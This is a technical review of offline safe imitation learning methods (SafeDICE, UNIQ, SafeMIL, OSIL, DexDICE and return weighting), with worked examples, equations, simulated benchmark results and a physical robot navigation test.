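Suppose rolling through a stop sign has a frequency of 0.10 in the unsorted log and 0.30 in the marked runs. If unsafe operators account for a 0.2 share of the unsorted log, the frequency among safe operators is (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.8, or 0.05. If the unsafe share is 0.3, that frequency is about 0.014. A share of 0.4 gives −0.033, which is impossible, so the share cannot be that high.

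Counting works in this toy example, but hardly any two records are identical in a log of camera images or joint angles. Jang and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish marked records from unsorted ones. If both sets have equal weight, an ideal classifier given a rolled stop would output 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 as the probability that it came from the marked set. Dividing 0.75 by 0.25, the probability that it came from the log, gives a density ratio of 3, so the action is three times as frequent in the marked runs as in the log.

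The density ratio is enough to calculate each record's weight. With an unsafe share of 0.2, a rolled stop gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, while an action that never appears in the marked runs gets 1.25. Rolled stops would then count half as much in training as they do for an ordinary clone.

SafeDICE also corrects these weights so that they fit together over time. A policy can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else, and weights calculated one record at a time may break this rule. A second network learns a number $\nu(s)$ for each state, and the final weight of a record that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is proportional to

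$$\frac{d_{\text{safe}}(x)}{d_{\text{log}}(x)}\, \exp\!\big(\gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In effect, an action gains weight if it leads to states where safe behaviour tends to follow. Approaching a junction too fast could therefore lose weight even if the classifier sees nothing wrong with the approach itself. Methods that reweight a log in this way, so that it resembles the data another policy would produce, form the DICE family, short for distribution correction estimation. When Jang and colleagues removed the correction over time on a walking-robot task, the results got worse.

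### Why the unsafe share is hard to find

If drivers roll through 10% of stops in the unsorted log and 30% in the runs marked unsafe, unsafe data could make up any share of the log up to one third. For example, the log would look the same if safe drivers rolled through 5% of stops and 20% of the data were unsafe, or if safe drivers rolled through 1.4% and 30% were unsafe. More recordings would give more precise estimates of the two frequencies, but would not show which explanation is right.

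Jang and colleagues choose the largest share that produces no negative frequencies, so they set $a$ to the smallest value of $d_{\text{log}}(x)/d_{\text{unsafe}}(x)$ over all pairs. If rolled stops had the smallest ratio, the share would be 0.33, and safe drivers would never roll a stop. Testing several values of $a$ and keeping the best would require running each resulting policy, which learning from a fixed log is supposed to avoid.

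This estimate is correct if unsafe operators do something that safe operators never do, because every occurrence of it in the log then comes from the unsafe part. If safe operators sometimes do each thing that unsafe operators do, the estimate is too high. The error approaches zero as the smallest ratio of safe to unsafe frequency approaches zero. For example, if the true unsafe share is 0.2 and that ratio is 0.1, the estimate is 0.28.

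The classifier can also make the estimate too low, because the minimum depends on a single record. If the classifier is wrongly 95% sure that one unsorted record belongs to the marked set, the estimated unsafe share cannot exceed about 0.05. The subtraction then leaves most of the unsafe behaviour in place.

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating the share in *DexDICE*, a method for safe runs and fast runs recorded separately. The share changes the size of the unsafe-to-safe ratio but not how the ratio ranks state-action pairs, so they rank the pairs and choose a cut-off.

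### How well the subtraction works

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks. For each task they trained one program to respect costs and another to ignore them, then mixed runs from both into the unsorted log. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the normalised reward, then the average cost.

| Task | Unsorted runs | Marked runs | Cloning the log | SafeDICE | Safe program's cost |
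|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5,000 | 80 | 100, 184 | 100, 155 | 72 |
| Walker | 2,000 | 10 | 98, 152 | 100, 69 | 56 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 50 | 100, 178 | 100, 148 | 97 |
| Goal | 2,000 | 50 | 94, 51 | 92, 39 | 14 |
| Button | 2,000 | 50 | 89, 98 | 71, 71 | 12 |

SafeDICE lowered the cost on every task. On Walker, the fraction of runs that violated the constraint fell from 22% to zero. Reward dropped noticeably only on Button, where the safe program itself earned less than half as much as the unsafe one. An older classifier-based method that needs the unsafe share as an input had higher costs than SafeDICE on all five tasks, even with the best of eight candidate values for that share.

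But on four tasks the cost was still well above the safe program's, so the subtraction did not recover that program's behaviour. Part of the Cartpole cost is unavoidable, because some starting positions force a violation. Underestimating the unsafe share of the log could explain some of the rest. If half the log is unsafe and the method subtracts only 30% of the log, 29% of what remains is unsafe.

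The team also varied the unsafe share on Walker, using logs of 1,250 or 1,500 runs in which 20%, 33%, 67% or 80% were unsafe. SafeDICE had better safety results than the alternatives each time, and also when the team cut the marked set from 50 runs to 20, 10 and 5. They conclude that the method works regardless of the mix, but Walker is the task on which it did best.

### Moving away from the marked runs

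Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) object in *UNIQ* that the behaviour left after subtracting the unsafe part of the log may not be worth copying. Their method looks for a policy that behaves as differently as possible from the marked runs, so they do not need to know what share of the log is unsafe.

UNIQ infers a reward for each state-action pair that makes the marked behaviour look bad. It represents this reward through $Q$, an estimate of the total reward that follows an action, and minimises

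$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[\tau(x)\, r_Q(x)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big] + \psi(r_Q).$$

The first term lowers the inferred reward $r_Q$ of unsafe behaviour. Here $\tau$ is the density ratio, so each rolled stop in the unsorted log counts as three unsafe records, and the method can use the whole log rather than just a few marked runs. The second term raises a policy's expected total reward from its starting state, and the third restrains the size of the rewards. Finally, the method clones the unsorted log, giving more weight to actions with a high inferred value.

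Hoang and colleagues tested how the unsafe share affects this by mixing 1,600 unsafe runs with 100, 400 or 1,600 safe ones. The paper labels these mixes difficulty levels 1, 2 and 3, in that order. However, the cost of plain cloning rose from level 1 to level 3, which makes sense only if the amount of safe data fell. The table therefore lists level 1 as half unsafe and level 3 as 94% unsafe. Each pair in the table gives reward, then cost.

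| Task | Unsafe share | Cloning the log | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 50% | 26.8, 42.7 | 26.6, 36.3 | 20.7, 23.5 |
| Point-Goal | 94% | 27.1, 51.0 | 27.1, 50.7 | 26.4, 40.6 |
| Car-Goal | 50% | 32.0, 43.4 | 29.8, 36.4 | 21.0, 15.4 |
| Car-Goal | 94% | 35.2, 56.2 | 35.1, 55.5 | 34.3, 53.1 |
| Point-Button | 50% | 25.9, 92.9 | 23.0, 66.5 | 8.8, 12.2 |
| Point-Button | 94% | 30.6, 130.9 | 30.3, 128.6 | 14.9, 55.5 |
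| Car-Button | 50% | 14.1, 132.3 | 11.8, 116.2 | 2.3, 35.9 |
| Car-Button | 94% | 24.8, 223.7 | 24.7, 232.5 | 14.0, 144.0 |

When 94% of the log was unsafe, SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning, and on Car-Button its cost was slightly higher. This suggests that its steady lead on Walker doesn't carry over to harder tasks or more lopsided logs.

UNIQ had the lowest cost in every row, but its results also depended on the mix of runs in the log. In theory the density ratio makes its inferred reward independent of what else the log contains, but the final step still copies actions from the log. With only 100 safe runs there is much less safe behaviour to copy, and on Car-Goal the benefit almost disappeared.

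Its reward was also much lower on the Button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that the unsafe runs there earned far more reward than the safe ones, so a policy that avoids the unsafe runs has no high-reward behaviour to follow. A robot that presses few buttons may have a low cost mainly because it attempts less.

A separate test used a log of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs and varied the marked set from 25 to 500 runs. Costs generally fell as the marked set grew, and UNIQ benefited most, reaching a lower cost than a policy cloned from the safe runs alone. With only five marked runs, it had a lower cost than SafeDICE on two tasks with a speed limit.

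### Finding the risky step in a marked run

A run marked unsafe may contain hundreds of ordinary steps and only a few dangerous ones. SafeDICE and UNIQ handle this through the density ratio, since ordinary steps are common in both sets. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost for each step directly, using multiple-instance learning. Labels in this method apply to groups of examples, called bags, and the learner must work out what each example contributes.

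SafeMIL fills one bag with runs marked unsafe and another with unsorted runs. A network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its runs. Training adjusts the network so that the marked bag scores higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the method can find a risky step that nobody has labelled.

Suppose that each run passes 20 stop signs. Drivers in the marked runs roll through five of them, and drivers in the unsorted runs roll through one on average. Let the network's cost be $x$ for a full stop and $y$ for a rolled one. Ignoring discounting, the difference between the scores is

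$$(15x + 5y) - (19x + y) = 4(y - x).$$

The network can increase this difference only by raising the penalty for rolled stops or lowering the penalty for full ones. It therefore learns that rolling is the risky part, even though the labels applied to whole runs. For the same reason, it would penalize anything else that is more common in the marked runs. If those drivers mostly drove at night, this confounding would make it penalize night driving too.

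An unsorted bag could contain only unsafe runs, which would make the comparison useless. If a fraction $p$ of the log is safe, a bag of $K$ runs includes at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. When 10% of the log is safe, this probability is 57% for a bag of eight runs and more than 99.999% for a bag of 128, the size the team used. But one safe run among 128 lowers the average cost by less than 1%. The team's proof that an unsorted bag with at least one safe run will score lower requires all unsafe runs to have similar costs.

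To save computation, the bags contain fragments of runs, each five or ten steps long. Some fragments of marked runs are harmless, but the marked bag should still have the higher average learned cost. The method then trains a policy to imitate the unsorted log, giving each run a weight that shrinks exponentially as its learned cost grows. With the team's settings, a run whose total learned cost is one unit higher than another's counts about a seventh as much.

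Burnwal and colleagues used 50 runs marked unsafe and 200 unsorted runs for each of six DSRL tasks. In the table, the first number is reward, where 1 matches the reward of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The second is the cost above that policy's cost, so a negative number means a lower cost.

| Task | Cloning the log | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.97, 14.7 | 0.97, 6.9 | 0.99, 1.2 |
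| Swimmer | 0.87, 89.8 | 0.88, 142.6 | 0.87, 10.2 |
| Ant | 1.00, 38.5 | 1.01, 41.0 | 0.95, 0.9 |
| Point-Circle | 1.08, 83.4 | 1.04, 65.4 | 0.94, 39.2 |
| Point-Goal | 1.70, 10.3 | 1.75, 11.1 | 1.46, 5.6 |
| Point-Button | 1.02, −10.7 | 1.08, −11.1 | 0.95, −10.3 |

SafeMIL had much lower costs on the three tasks with a speed limit. On Point-Circle, however, a simpler method that ranks every unsorted run above every marked one reduced the excess cost to 4.8, and on Point-Button all the methods were close. The team varied the bag size but not the unsafe share. Larger bags lowered the cost on Swimmer up to a certain size, but the effect was small and uneven on Point-Goal.

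The logs were also tidier than most real ones. Safe runs came from the lowest-cost quarter of each dataset and unsafe runs from the highest-cost quarter, with nothing in between. A follow-up, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), kept every run that earned more than half the maximum reward, whatever its cost. On Point-Circle this gave 673 unsorted runs with an average cost of 130, while the 50 runs marked unsafe averaged 248.

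OSIL learns step costs from similar comparisons between marked and unsorted fragments. It also trains the network to represent steps from the same fragment similarly, which lowered the cost on every task except Swimmer. Its bigger change is to use the step costs to train a second network that predicts the total cost following an action, and then to train the policy to imitate the whole log while penalising actions with a high predicted total. The policy can therefore depart from the recorded actions where they seem likely to lead to high costs, even in an otherwise good run.

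Since the log contains no rewards, the policy has to stay competent by imitating the operators. The team proved a limit on how much reward the policy can lose, and this limit is tighter when the policy stays closer to the log. This helps only if the operators in the log were good at the task, an assumption the team names as the main limitation.

OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best alternative, averaged over the same six tasks. SafeDICE performed much like plain cloning on most of them. The learned costs matched the true ones well on Walker, Ant and Point-Circle, but only partly on the other three tasks. On Point-Circle, results worsened as the team cut the marked set from 50 runs to five, shrank the unsorted log, or replaced up to half of the marked runs with ordinary ones.

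### When the marked runs leave something out

All four methods rely on the marked runs for examples of unsafe behaviour. Crash recordings may be a poor set of examples, because a skilled driver who takes risks can go years without crashing.

Suppose a log is 70% cautious, 15% novice and 15% reckless driving, and the runs marked unsafe are crash recordings, all from novices. If novices make some errors that nobody else makes, SafeDICE's rule sets the unsafe share at 15%, half the true 30%. Subtracting that share removes the novices but leaves all the reckless driving, which then makes up 17.6% of the remaining data. Adding a few reckless runs to the marked set helps little. If they make up a tenth of it, the reckless share after subtraction is still 16%.

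The other methods also miss unsafe habits that never appear in the marked runs. UNIQ's training does not steer the policy away from such a habit. In SafeMIL and OSIL, the habit adds only to the score of the unsorted runs, so training lowers its estimated cost.

Jang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on a small grid map with two unsafe routes, which appeared in different proportions in the marked and unsorted runs. SafeDICE avoided both routes, a better result than the subtraction alone would suggest, but the marked runs included examples of both. The SafeDICE, UNIQ and OSIL teams also tested their methods with fewer marked runs. That test is limited too, because it reduces the examples of every kind of violation instead of removing one kind entirely.

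For two navigation tasks in the *OSIL* experiments, Burnwal and colleagues filled part of the marked set with low-reward runs, which left high-cost behaviour under-represented. None of the methods learned a safe policy. The unsorted log also contained low-reward runs this time, so the shortage of high-cost examples may not fully explain the failure.

Seo and colleagues ran the broadest test of SafeDICE, on all 38 DSRL tasks, and found that it exceeded the cost limit on 20. They attribute this to marked runs that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour, but they did not vary the coverage to check. In the same comparison, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the limit on 18 tasks and COptiDICE, another DICE method, on 19, although both had the true costs. Gaps in the marked runs cannot explain those failures, so some of SafeDICE's failures may also have other causes.

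One possible explanation is the share of unsafe runs. Seo and colleagues list SafeDICE's inputs as unsafe runs and high-reward runs, rather than unsafe runs and the full log. On 36 of the 38 tasks, more than half of the high-reward runs were unsafe, and on several tasks more than 90% were. If those runs served as the unsorted log, SafeDICE was trained on the kind of mix in which Hoang and colleagues found it little better than plain cloning.

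## One operator's cautious and fast driving of a robot, recorded separately

The methods in the previous section learn from examples of what to avoid, and can fail when those examples are incomplete. DexDICE, which Seo and colleagues published in November 2026, learns from two kinds of examples to follow. An operator records a few cautious runs, which show safe, acceptable behaviour but may be slow, and a few fast runs, which show how to do the task well but may be unsafe. A larger unsorted log supplies further examples, and none of the data needs a reward or a cost.

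*Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had already combined two such sets of demonstrations in simulated driving. A fast program averaged 25.6 crashes and road departures per test and reached its destination 97% of the time. A safe program averaged 9.1 but arrived only 62% of the time. A learner that used demonstrations from both averaged 8.9 and arrived 93% of the time, while the same learner without them averaged 23.3. A second learner barely became safer with the demonstrations and arrived less often. The method learns by trial and error and needs the true rewards and costs, whereas DexDICE needs neither.

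### Copying how often, or only whether

Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a square six places to its right, with a hazard in between. Going straight through the hazard takes 6 moves, a shortcut just beside it takes 8, and a long way round takes 14. The fast operator nearly always goes through the hazard or takes the shortcut, and the cautious operator takes the shortcut in one run out of ten.

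One way to combine them is to stay close to both sets of frequencies:

$$\min_{d}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{fast}}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{cautious}}).$$

Here $d$ is how often the policy produces each state-action pair, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the cautious runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another. If the robot chooses a route only once, the best $d$ is proportional to $d_{\text{fast}}^{1/(1+\alpha)}\, d_{\text{cautious}}^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The figures below are illustrative calculations.

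| | Hazard | Shortcut | Long way | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast runs | 79% | 20% | 1% | 6.5 |
| Cautious runs | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% | 13.4 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Matching, α = 1 | 11% | 53% | 36% | 9.9 |
| Matching, α = 10 | 0.3% | 15% | 85% | 13.1 |
| Support restriction | 0% | 95% | 5% | 8.3 |

If the penalty for departing from the cautious operator's behaviour is weak, the robot still drives through the hazard. A strong penalty keeps it out, but also makes it take the long way as often as that operator did, because the penalty applies to any departure from how often the operator made each choice.

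The last row uses a different rule that excludes the hazard, which the cautious operator almost never entered, and otherwise keeps the fast operator's preferences. Of the remaining routes, the fast operator took the shortcut 20 times as often as the long way, so the policy does too. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) defines a support constraint as one where the policy gives no probability to actions that never appear in the recorded behaviour, but the frequencies of the other actions do not skew it.

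The problem with matching gets worse when one value of $\alpha$ has to suit every situation. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of timid and aggressive drivers who differ when merging but all stop at red lights. The team built a maze where the recorded moves agreed in narrow corridors and varied widely in open rooms. Two standard methods got stuck in the rooms under a tight constraint to stay close to the log, and hit the corridor walls under a looser one. A method based on support reached the goal 80% of the time. The team also found that common benchmark logs lack this uneven variation, which may be why matching does well on them.

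A softer version of the support constraint limits how much more often the policy may do something than it was done in the log. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, penalise a policy only when the ratio of these two frequencies exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 10, the grid robot could take the shortcut every time without penalty, but would be penalised for entering the hazard in more than 1% of runs. Yu and colleagues use the limit to keep the policy near a large unsorted log, where its estimates are reliable. Seo and colleagues instead keep the policy near the cautious runs, for safety. They describe DexDICE as the first imitation method in the DICE family with an explicit support constraint, although Yu and colleagues' earlier method already had much the same aim.

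### Where DexDICE draws the line

DexDICE solves

$$\min_{d}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{fast}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(d) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(d_{\text{cautious}}),$$

along with SafeDICE's requirement that the frequencies fit together over time.

Exact matches between records are rare, so the program estimates the support from a classifier's density ratios. A low ratio means a pair is rare in the cautious runs compared with the unsorted log.

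The user then chooses $\kappa$, the fraction of cautious records that the method may reject. The program sorts the cautious records by density ratio, sets the threshold so that this fraction falls below it, and applies the threshold to the whole log. In the grid example, if the log is an equal mix of both operators, the hazard has the lowest ratio, followed by the shortcut and then the long way. With $\kappa$ at 1%, the threshold falls at the shortcut's ratio, so the program rejects the hazard and keeps the shortcut. With $\kappa$ at 20%, the threshold rises to the long way's ratio, so the program also rejects the shortcut. A larger $\kappa$ is therefore stricter, and the first cautious records to be rejected are those that most resemble the rest of the log.

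The last step is a weighted clone of the unsorted log. A record $x$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{d_{\text{fast}}(x)}{d_{\text{log}}(x)}\; e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{1}(x)}\; \exp\!\big(\gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(x)$ is 1 if the record passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The first factor favours what the fast operator did, and the last accounts for where an action leads, as in SafeDICE. Training adjusts $\lambda$, which the robot experiment started at 5. At that value a record that passes counts 148 times as much as a similar one that fails. Rejected records therefore lose most of their influence but not all of it.

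Seo and colleagues first compared the two rules on an 11 by 11 grid with unsafe zones along the diagonal, where they could calculate the best solution exactly. They varied how good the cautious policy was and how safe the fast one was, and tried a wide range of values for $\alpha$ and for the support threshold. Matching earned less reward when the cautious policy was poor, even though they kept the best safe result from each range. The support constraint kept reward high and cost low throughout.

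### What the guarantee needs

The team proved that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy has zero probability of entering the unsafe region, which is everything in the log that the cautious operator's behaviour never includes. A perfect classifier would give pairs in this region a score of zero, so if the real classifier's error is always smaller than the threshold, none of them can pass.

This makes the policy safe only if everything in the cautious support is safe. If some of it is unsafe, ignoring frequency becomes a weakness. Suppose a cautious driver rolls through one stop sign in 50. A $\kappa$ of 1% cannot reject all of those records, so the constraint would allow the policy to roll through every sign. Matching frequencies would at least push the policy towards rolling through only one in 50.

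The two styles must also overlap enough for some policy to complete the task using only behaviour found in both. They don't have to share a complete run, because the policy can combine parts of different runs. If the styles don't overlap, any policy that satisfies the constraint is infinitely far from the fast runs. A different distance measure would make the problem solvable, but the resulting policy would do little more than imitate the cautious runs.

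The proof also sets a minimum for $\kappa$:

$$\kappa > \kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, $n$ is the number of independent cautious records, and $\kappa_0$ is the fraction of cautious behaviour that even a perfect classifier would score low. With $\delta$ at 5% and $\kappa$ at 1%, $n$ must exceed 18,400 even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. The main simulations used ten cautious runs, which would each need more than 1,800 steps, and consecutive steps in a run are far from independent. With $\kappa$ at 20%, 47 independent records would be enough, but the method could then discard a fifth of the cautious behaviour.

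The classifier also seems less accurate than the proof requires. On 11 tasks, it ranked a random safe pair above a random unsafe one 64% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. To accept no unsafe pairs while rejecting only 1% of safe ones, it would have to do this at least 99% of the time. If the test counted every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, some of the shortfall is harmless, because those runs contain many ordinary steps.

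Unlike the ideal policy in the theorem, the trained policy can always leave the support, because it draws its actions from a bell curve that gives every possible action some probability. On six tasks, an average of 14.9% of its actions fell outside the estimated support, and 38.2% did on one running-robot task. All six policies still had average costs within the limit, so many of these actions must have been harmless.

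Seo and colleagues reduced the average to 0.9% by adjusting each action before the robot took it, raising its classifier score until it passed the threshold. Cost fell by about a fifth and reward by 4%. This correction can't help in a state where no action passes.

### Results on the 38 tasks

To test DexDICE more widely, the team relabelled the 38 DSRL tasks. They called a run safe if its total cost was below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. They called it high-performing if its reward was above the 90th percentile of the safe runs, whatever its cost. They used ten random runs of each kind as the cautious and fast sets, and the whole log as the unsorted data. They kept $\kappa$ at 1% throughout.

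In the table, "best" is the number of tasks on which a method earned the most reward, or nearly tied for the most, among methods that stayed within the cost limit. Each pair gives average reward, then average cost, where a cost of 1 is the limit.

| Method | Within limit | Best | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast runs | 5 | 1 | 0.46, 1.99 | 0.57, 1.47 | 0.76, 1.68 |
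| Matching, policy trained on cautious runs | 32 | 9 | 0.27, 0.68 | 0.46, 1.02 | 0.33, 0.28 |
| Matching, policy trained on the whole log | 12 | 5 | 0.47, 1.84 | 0.63, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.79 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 20 | 8 | 0.43, 1.46 | 0.44, 0.99 | 0.23, 0.04 |
| TraC | 29 | 9 | 0.19, 0.86 | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.23, 0.04 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.37, 0.71 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.69 |

DexDICE stayed within the limit on 31 tasks and was the best safe method on 19. One form of frequency matching was safe on 32, but usually earned less reward. The Constrained Decision Transformer and TraC normally use recorded rewards and costs, but here they had to use labels that the team derived from DexDICE's classifiers, which probably worsened their results.

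TraC, the Constrained Decision Transformer and the cautious form of matching stayed within the limit on all nine MetaDrive driving tasks, while DexDICE did so on seven. DexDICE reached 1.29 times the limit on a medium road with sparse traffic and 1.76 times on a hard road with average traffic. On the seven tasks where it was safe, its reward averaged 0.46, compared with 0.33 for cautious matching, but each of these two methods had the best safe result on five tasks.

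The comparison with matching is also imperfect. The version that was safe on 32 tasks trains its policy only on the ten cautious runs, while the other trains on the whole log, as DexDICE does. Both used an $\alpha$ of 0.1 on every task. With a pull that weak, the robot in the grid example goes through the hazard 68% of the time, so a stronger pull might have made the whole-log version safer, though probably slower.

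Three of DexDICE's seven failures were on tasks in which a robot has to circle an area. In these tasks, fewer than 10% of the high-performing runs were also safe. That was true of nine tasks in total, and DexDICE broke the limit on three of those nine and four of the other 29. The small overlap between high-performing and safe runs may therefore explain some of the failures, but not most of them.

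The relabelling also departs from the theory. A run labelled "safe" could include dozens of unsafe steps if their total stayed below the limit, so the cautious support was not always safe.

### Fewer and poorer demonstrations

For finer control, the team trained four programs on each of six tasks. Two stayed within a safety limit and two did not. In each pair, one program performed well and the other about half as well. The cautious set mixed runs from the two safe programs, and the fast set mixed runs from the two high-performing ones.

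They first varied the size of one set from 2 to 20 runs and kept the other at 10. Averaged over the six tasks, DexDICE stayed within the limit and earned the most reward of the safe methods, but it did poorly when it had only two cautious runs, too few for the classifier to learn where safe behaviour ends.

The team then kept each set at 20 runs and varied the share of runs that were both safe and high-performing from 5% to 95%. Lowering this share in the cautious set made its runs slower, but DexDICE still performed well, as expected of a method that ignores frequency. In the fast set, a lower share meant less safe runs, and DexDICE failed at 5%, when only one of the 20 fast runs was safe.

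But DexDICE did not always fail when the fast set had no safe runs. In another test, on six of the DSRL tasks, the team included a run in the fast set only if its reward was higher than that of every safe run in the log, and DexDICE still kept the cost within the limit on four tasks. Unsafe runs can contain long safe stretches, so the share of safe runs is only a rough guide to how much the two styles overlap.

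The reverse problem occurs when the cautious set contains unsafe runs. On one circling task with 200 runs in each set, DexDICE kept its reward high and cost low when the team replaced a moderate share of the cautious runs with unsafe ones. One form of frequency matching also continued to perform well. With so many runs, the unsafe pairs may have stayed rare enough to fall below the threshold, but this would be harder to rely on with only ten runs.

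### The robot in the arena

For the physical test, one operator used a joystick to drive a four-wheeled robot, about 75 by 67 centimetres, past two obstacles to a goal. The unsorted log contained all 114 recorded runs, including 10 deliberately aggressive and 10 deliberately conservative ones.

A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal within 50 seconds without a collision. The team counted a safety violation at every step when the laser scanner measured an obstacle less than 0.65 metres away, slightly more than the robot's radius. They first checked the policies in a simulator, then ran ten trials of each method on the real robot.

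| Method | Successes | Seconds to goal | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the conservative runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 | 3.81% |
| Cloning records that pass the threshold | 6 of 10 | 15.8 | 6.38% |
| Matching, policy trained on the whole log | 8 of 10 | 15.9 | 0.69% |
| FISOR-IL, using estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 | 4.89% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 | 0.00% |

FISOR-IL is an imitation-learning version of a method that learns which situations can still be kept safe and restricts the policy accordingly. The times cover only successful trials.

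DexDICE had the best results, but ten trials give little evidence about rare failures. A robot that failed one trial in four would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The closest competing method's violations amounted to about one step in a 16-second journey, and it failed two trials because it took overcautious detours and ran out of time. The team did not test the cautious form of matching on the robot, although that form had stayed within the limit on the most tasks in simulation.

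Several things could explain why a clone trained only on conservative runs came too close to obstacles on nearly 4% of its steps. Ten runs cover only a narrow band of the arena, so small copying errors could soon take the robot outside that band. The operator may also have passed an obstacle on different sides in different runs, and the clone could have steered towards the average of those paths. Although the operator was trying to be careful, the conservative runs may themselves have contained violations. The paper doesn't report how often the robot came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle in those runs.

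The second method in the table applied a simple filter to the larger log, cloning the records that passed a threshold like DexDICE's, and it had the most violations. Seo and colleagues say that this filter was too permissive on the real robot. So DexDICE's advantage presumably came from the rest of its weighting, which depends on where each action leads and which actions are typical of the fast runs.

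DexDICE's speed is harder to explain. Its policy took less than half as long as the clone of the conservative runs, yet its actions were supposed to stay within the conservative operator's support. The robot's speed is part of the state, so if that operator drove slowly everywhere, fast driving was outside the support. The conservative runs may have included quick stretches in open space, or the classifier may have accepted fast driving that was absent from those runs, in which case safety depended on the classifier generalising well. The team used a $\kappa$ of 20% here rather than the 1% used in simulation, so the threshold was at least strict.

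Having one person act out both styles probably increased the overlap between them, because that person had the same reactions, the same feel for the joystick and perhaps the same favourite routes in all 114 runs. Two people would also differ in ways unrelated to safety. If the fast driver liked to pass obstacles on the left and the cautious driver on the right, the classifier could reject passing on the left as unsafe, which is another case of confounding. Someone told to drive aggressively may also take different risks from someone who habitually does so, and the habitual driver's runs would not come already sorted by style. The simulated logs came from separately trained programs, which is closer to having several operators, but the team did not repeat the robot test with two people.

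## Weighting runs by outcome or by their effect on the learner

DexDICE needs someone to record cautious and fast runs separately. Many logs mix the two but give a reward for every step, so a learner can add up the rewards in each run to get its return, and give runs with higher returns more weight. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, developed a simple version of this for logs with a few good runs among many poor ones.

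### Weighting runs by their return

If 95 of 100 runs come from novices, a method that keeps the policy close to the log's mix of behaviour keeps it close to a novice's, and the five expert runs have little effect. Methods that penalise unfamiliar actions have a similar problem. They are designed to do at least as well as the average operator, who in such a log is not much better than a novice.

Hong and colleagues rescale the returns so that the worst run in the log scores 0 and the best scores 1. Every record in run $i$, whose rescaled return is $G_i$, then gets a weight proportional to

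$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\alpha)} .$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best runs. Any offline method can train on the reweighted log, including behavioural cloning.

Suppose a log has 5 runs with a return of 1, 15 with a return of 0.8 and 80 with a return of 0, all equally long.

| Temperature | Weight on the 5 best | Weight on the next 15 | Weight on the 80 worst | Average return | Effective sample size |
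|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.17 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 39% | 42% | 0.50 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.85 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 29% | 0.05% | 0.94 | 9 |

The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted runs that would give an equally precise average. At a temperature of 0.1, which the team used for two of its learning methods, a log of 100 runs has an effective sample size of about nine. Averages calculated from it have more than three times the margin of error they would have with equal weights. Any hazard that appears only in the poor runs also gets almost no weight in training. If one operator supplied all the best runs, the weighted log is even less varied than the figure of nine implies.

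A run may also earn a high return because it had an easy start. To correct for this, the team predicts each run's return from its starting state and uses the difference between the actual and predicted returns. The correction made no visible difference in the main experiments, probably because the starting positions barely varied.

Those experiments used four simulated robots that learn to walk, hop or run, and mixed good data with data from a program that acted at random. The table gives the scores of cloned policies when the good data came from an expert program, which itself scores 1. In each pair, the first policy learned from equally weighted runs and the second from return-weighted runs.

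| Expert share | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.04, 0.87 | 0.01, 1.01 | 0.02, 0.11 | 0.31, 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.05, 1.05 | 0.03, 1.06 | 0.02, 0.76 | 0.34, 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.04, 1.10 | 0.01, 1.08 | 0.80, 0.92 | 0.44, 1.21 |

Weighting produced near-expert performance or better on three of the four robots with an expert share of only 5%. Plain cloning almost completely failed on the hopper and walker even with a 50% share. The random runs probably ended in early falls, so they would dominate the records from near the start of a run, when a clone has to begin moving. The half-cheetah's runs don't end when it falls, which may be why plain cloning reached 0.80 on that robot.

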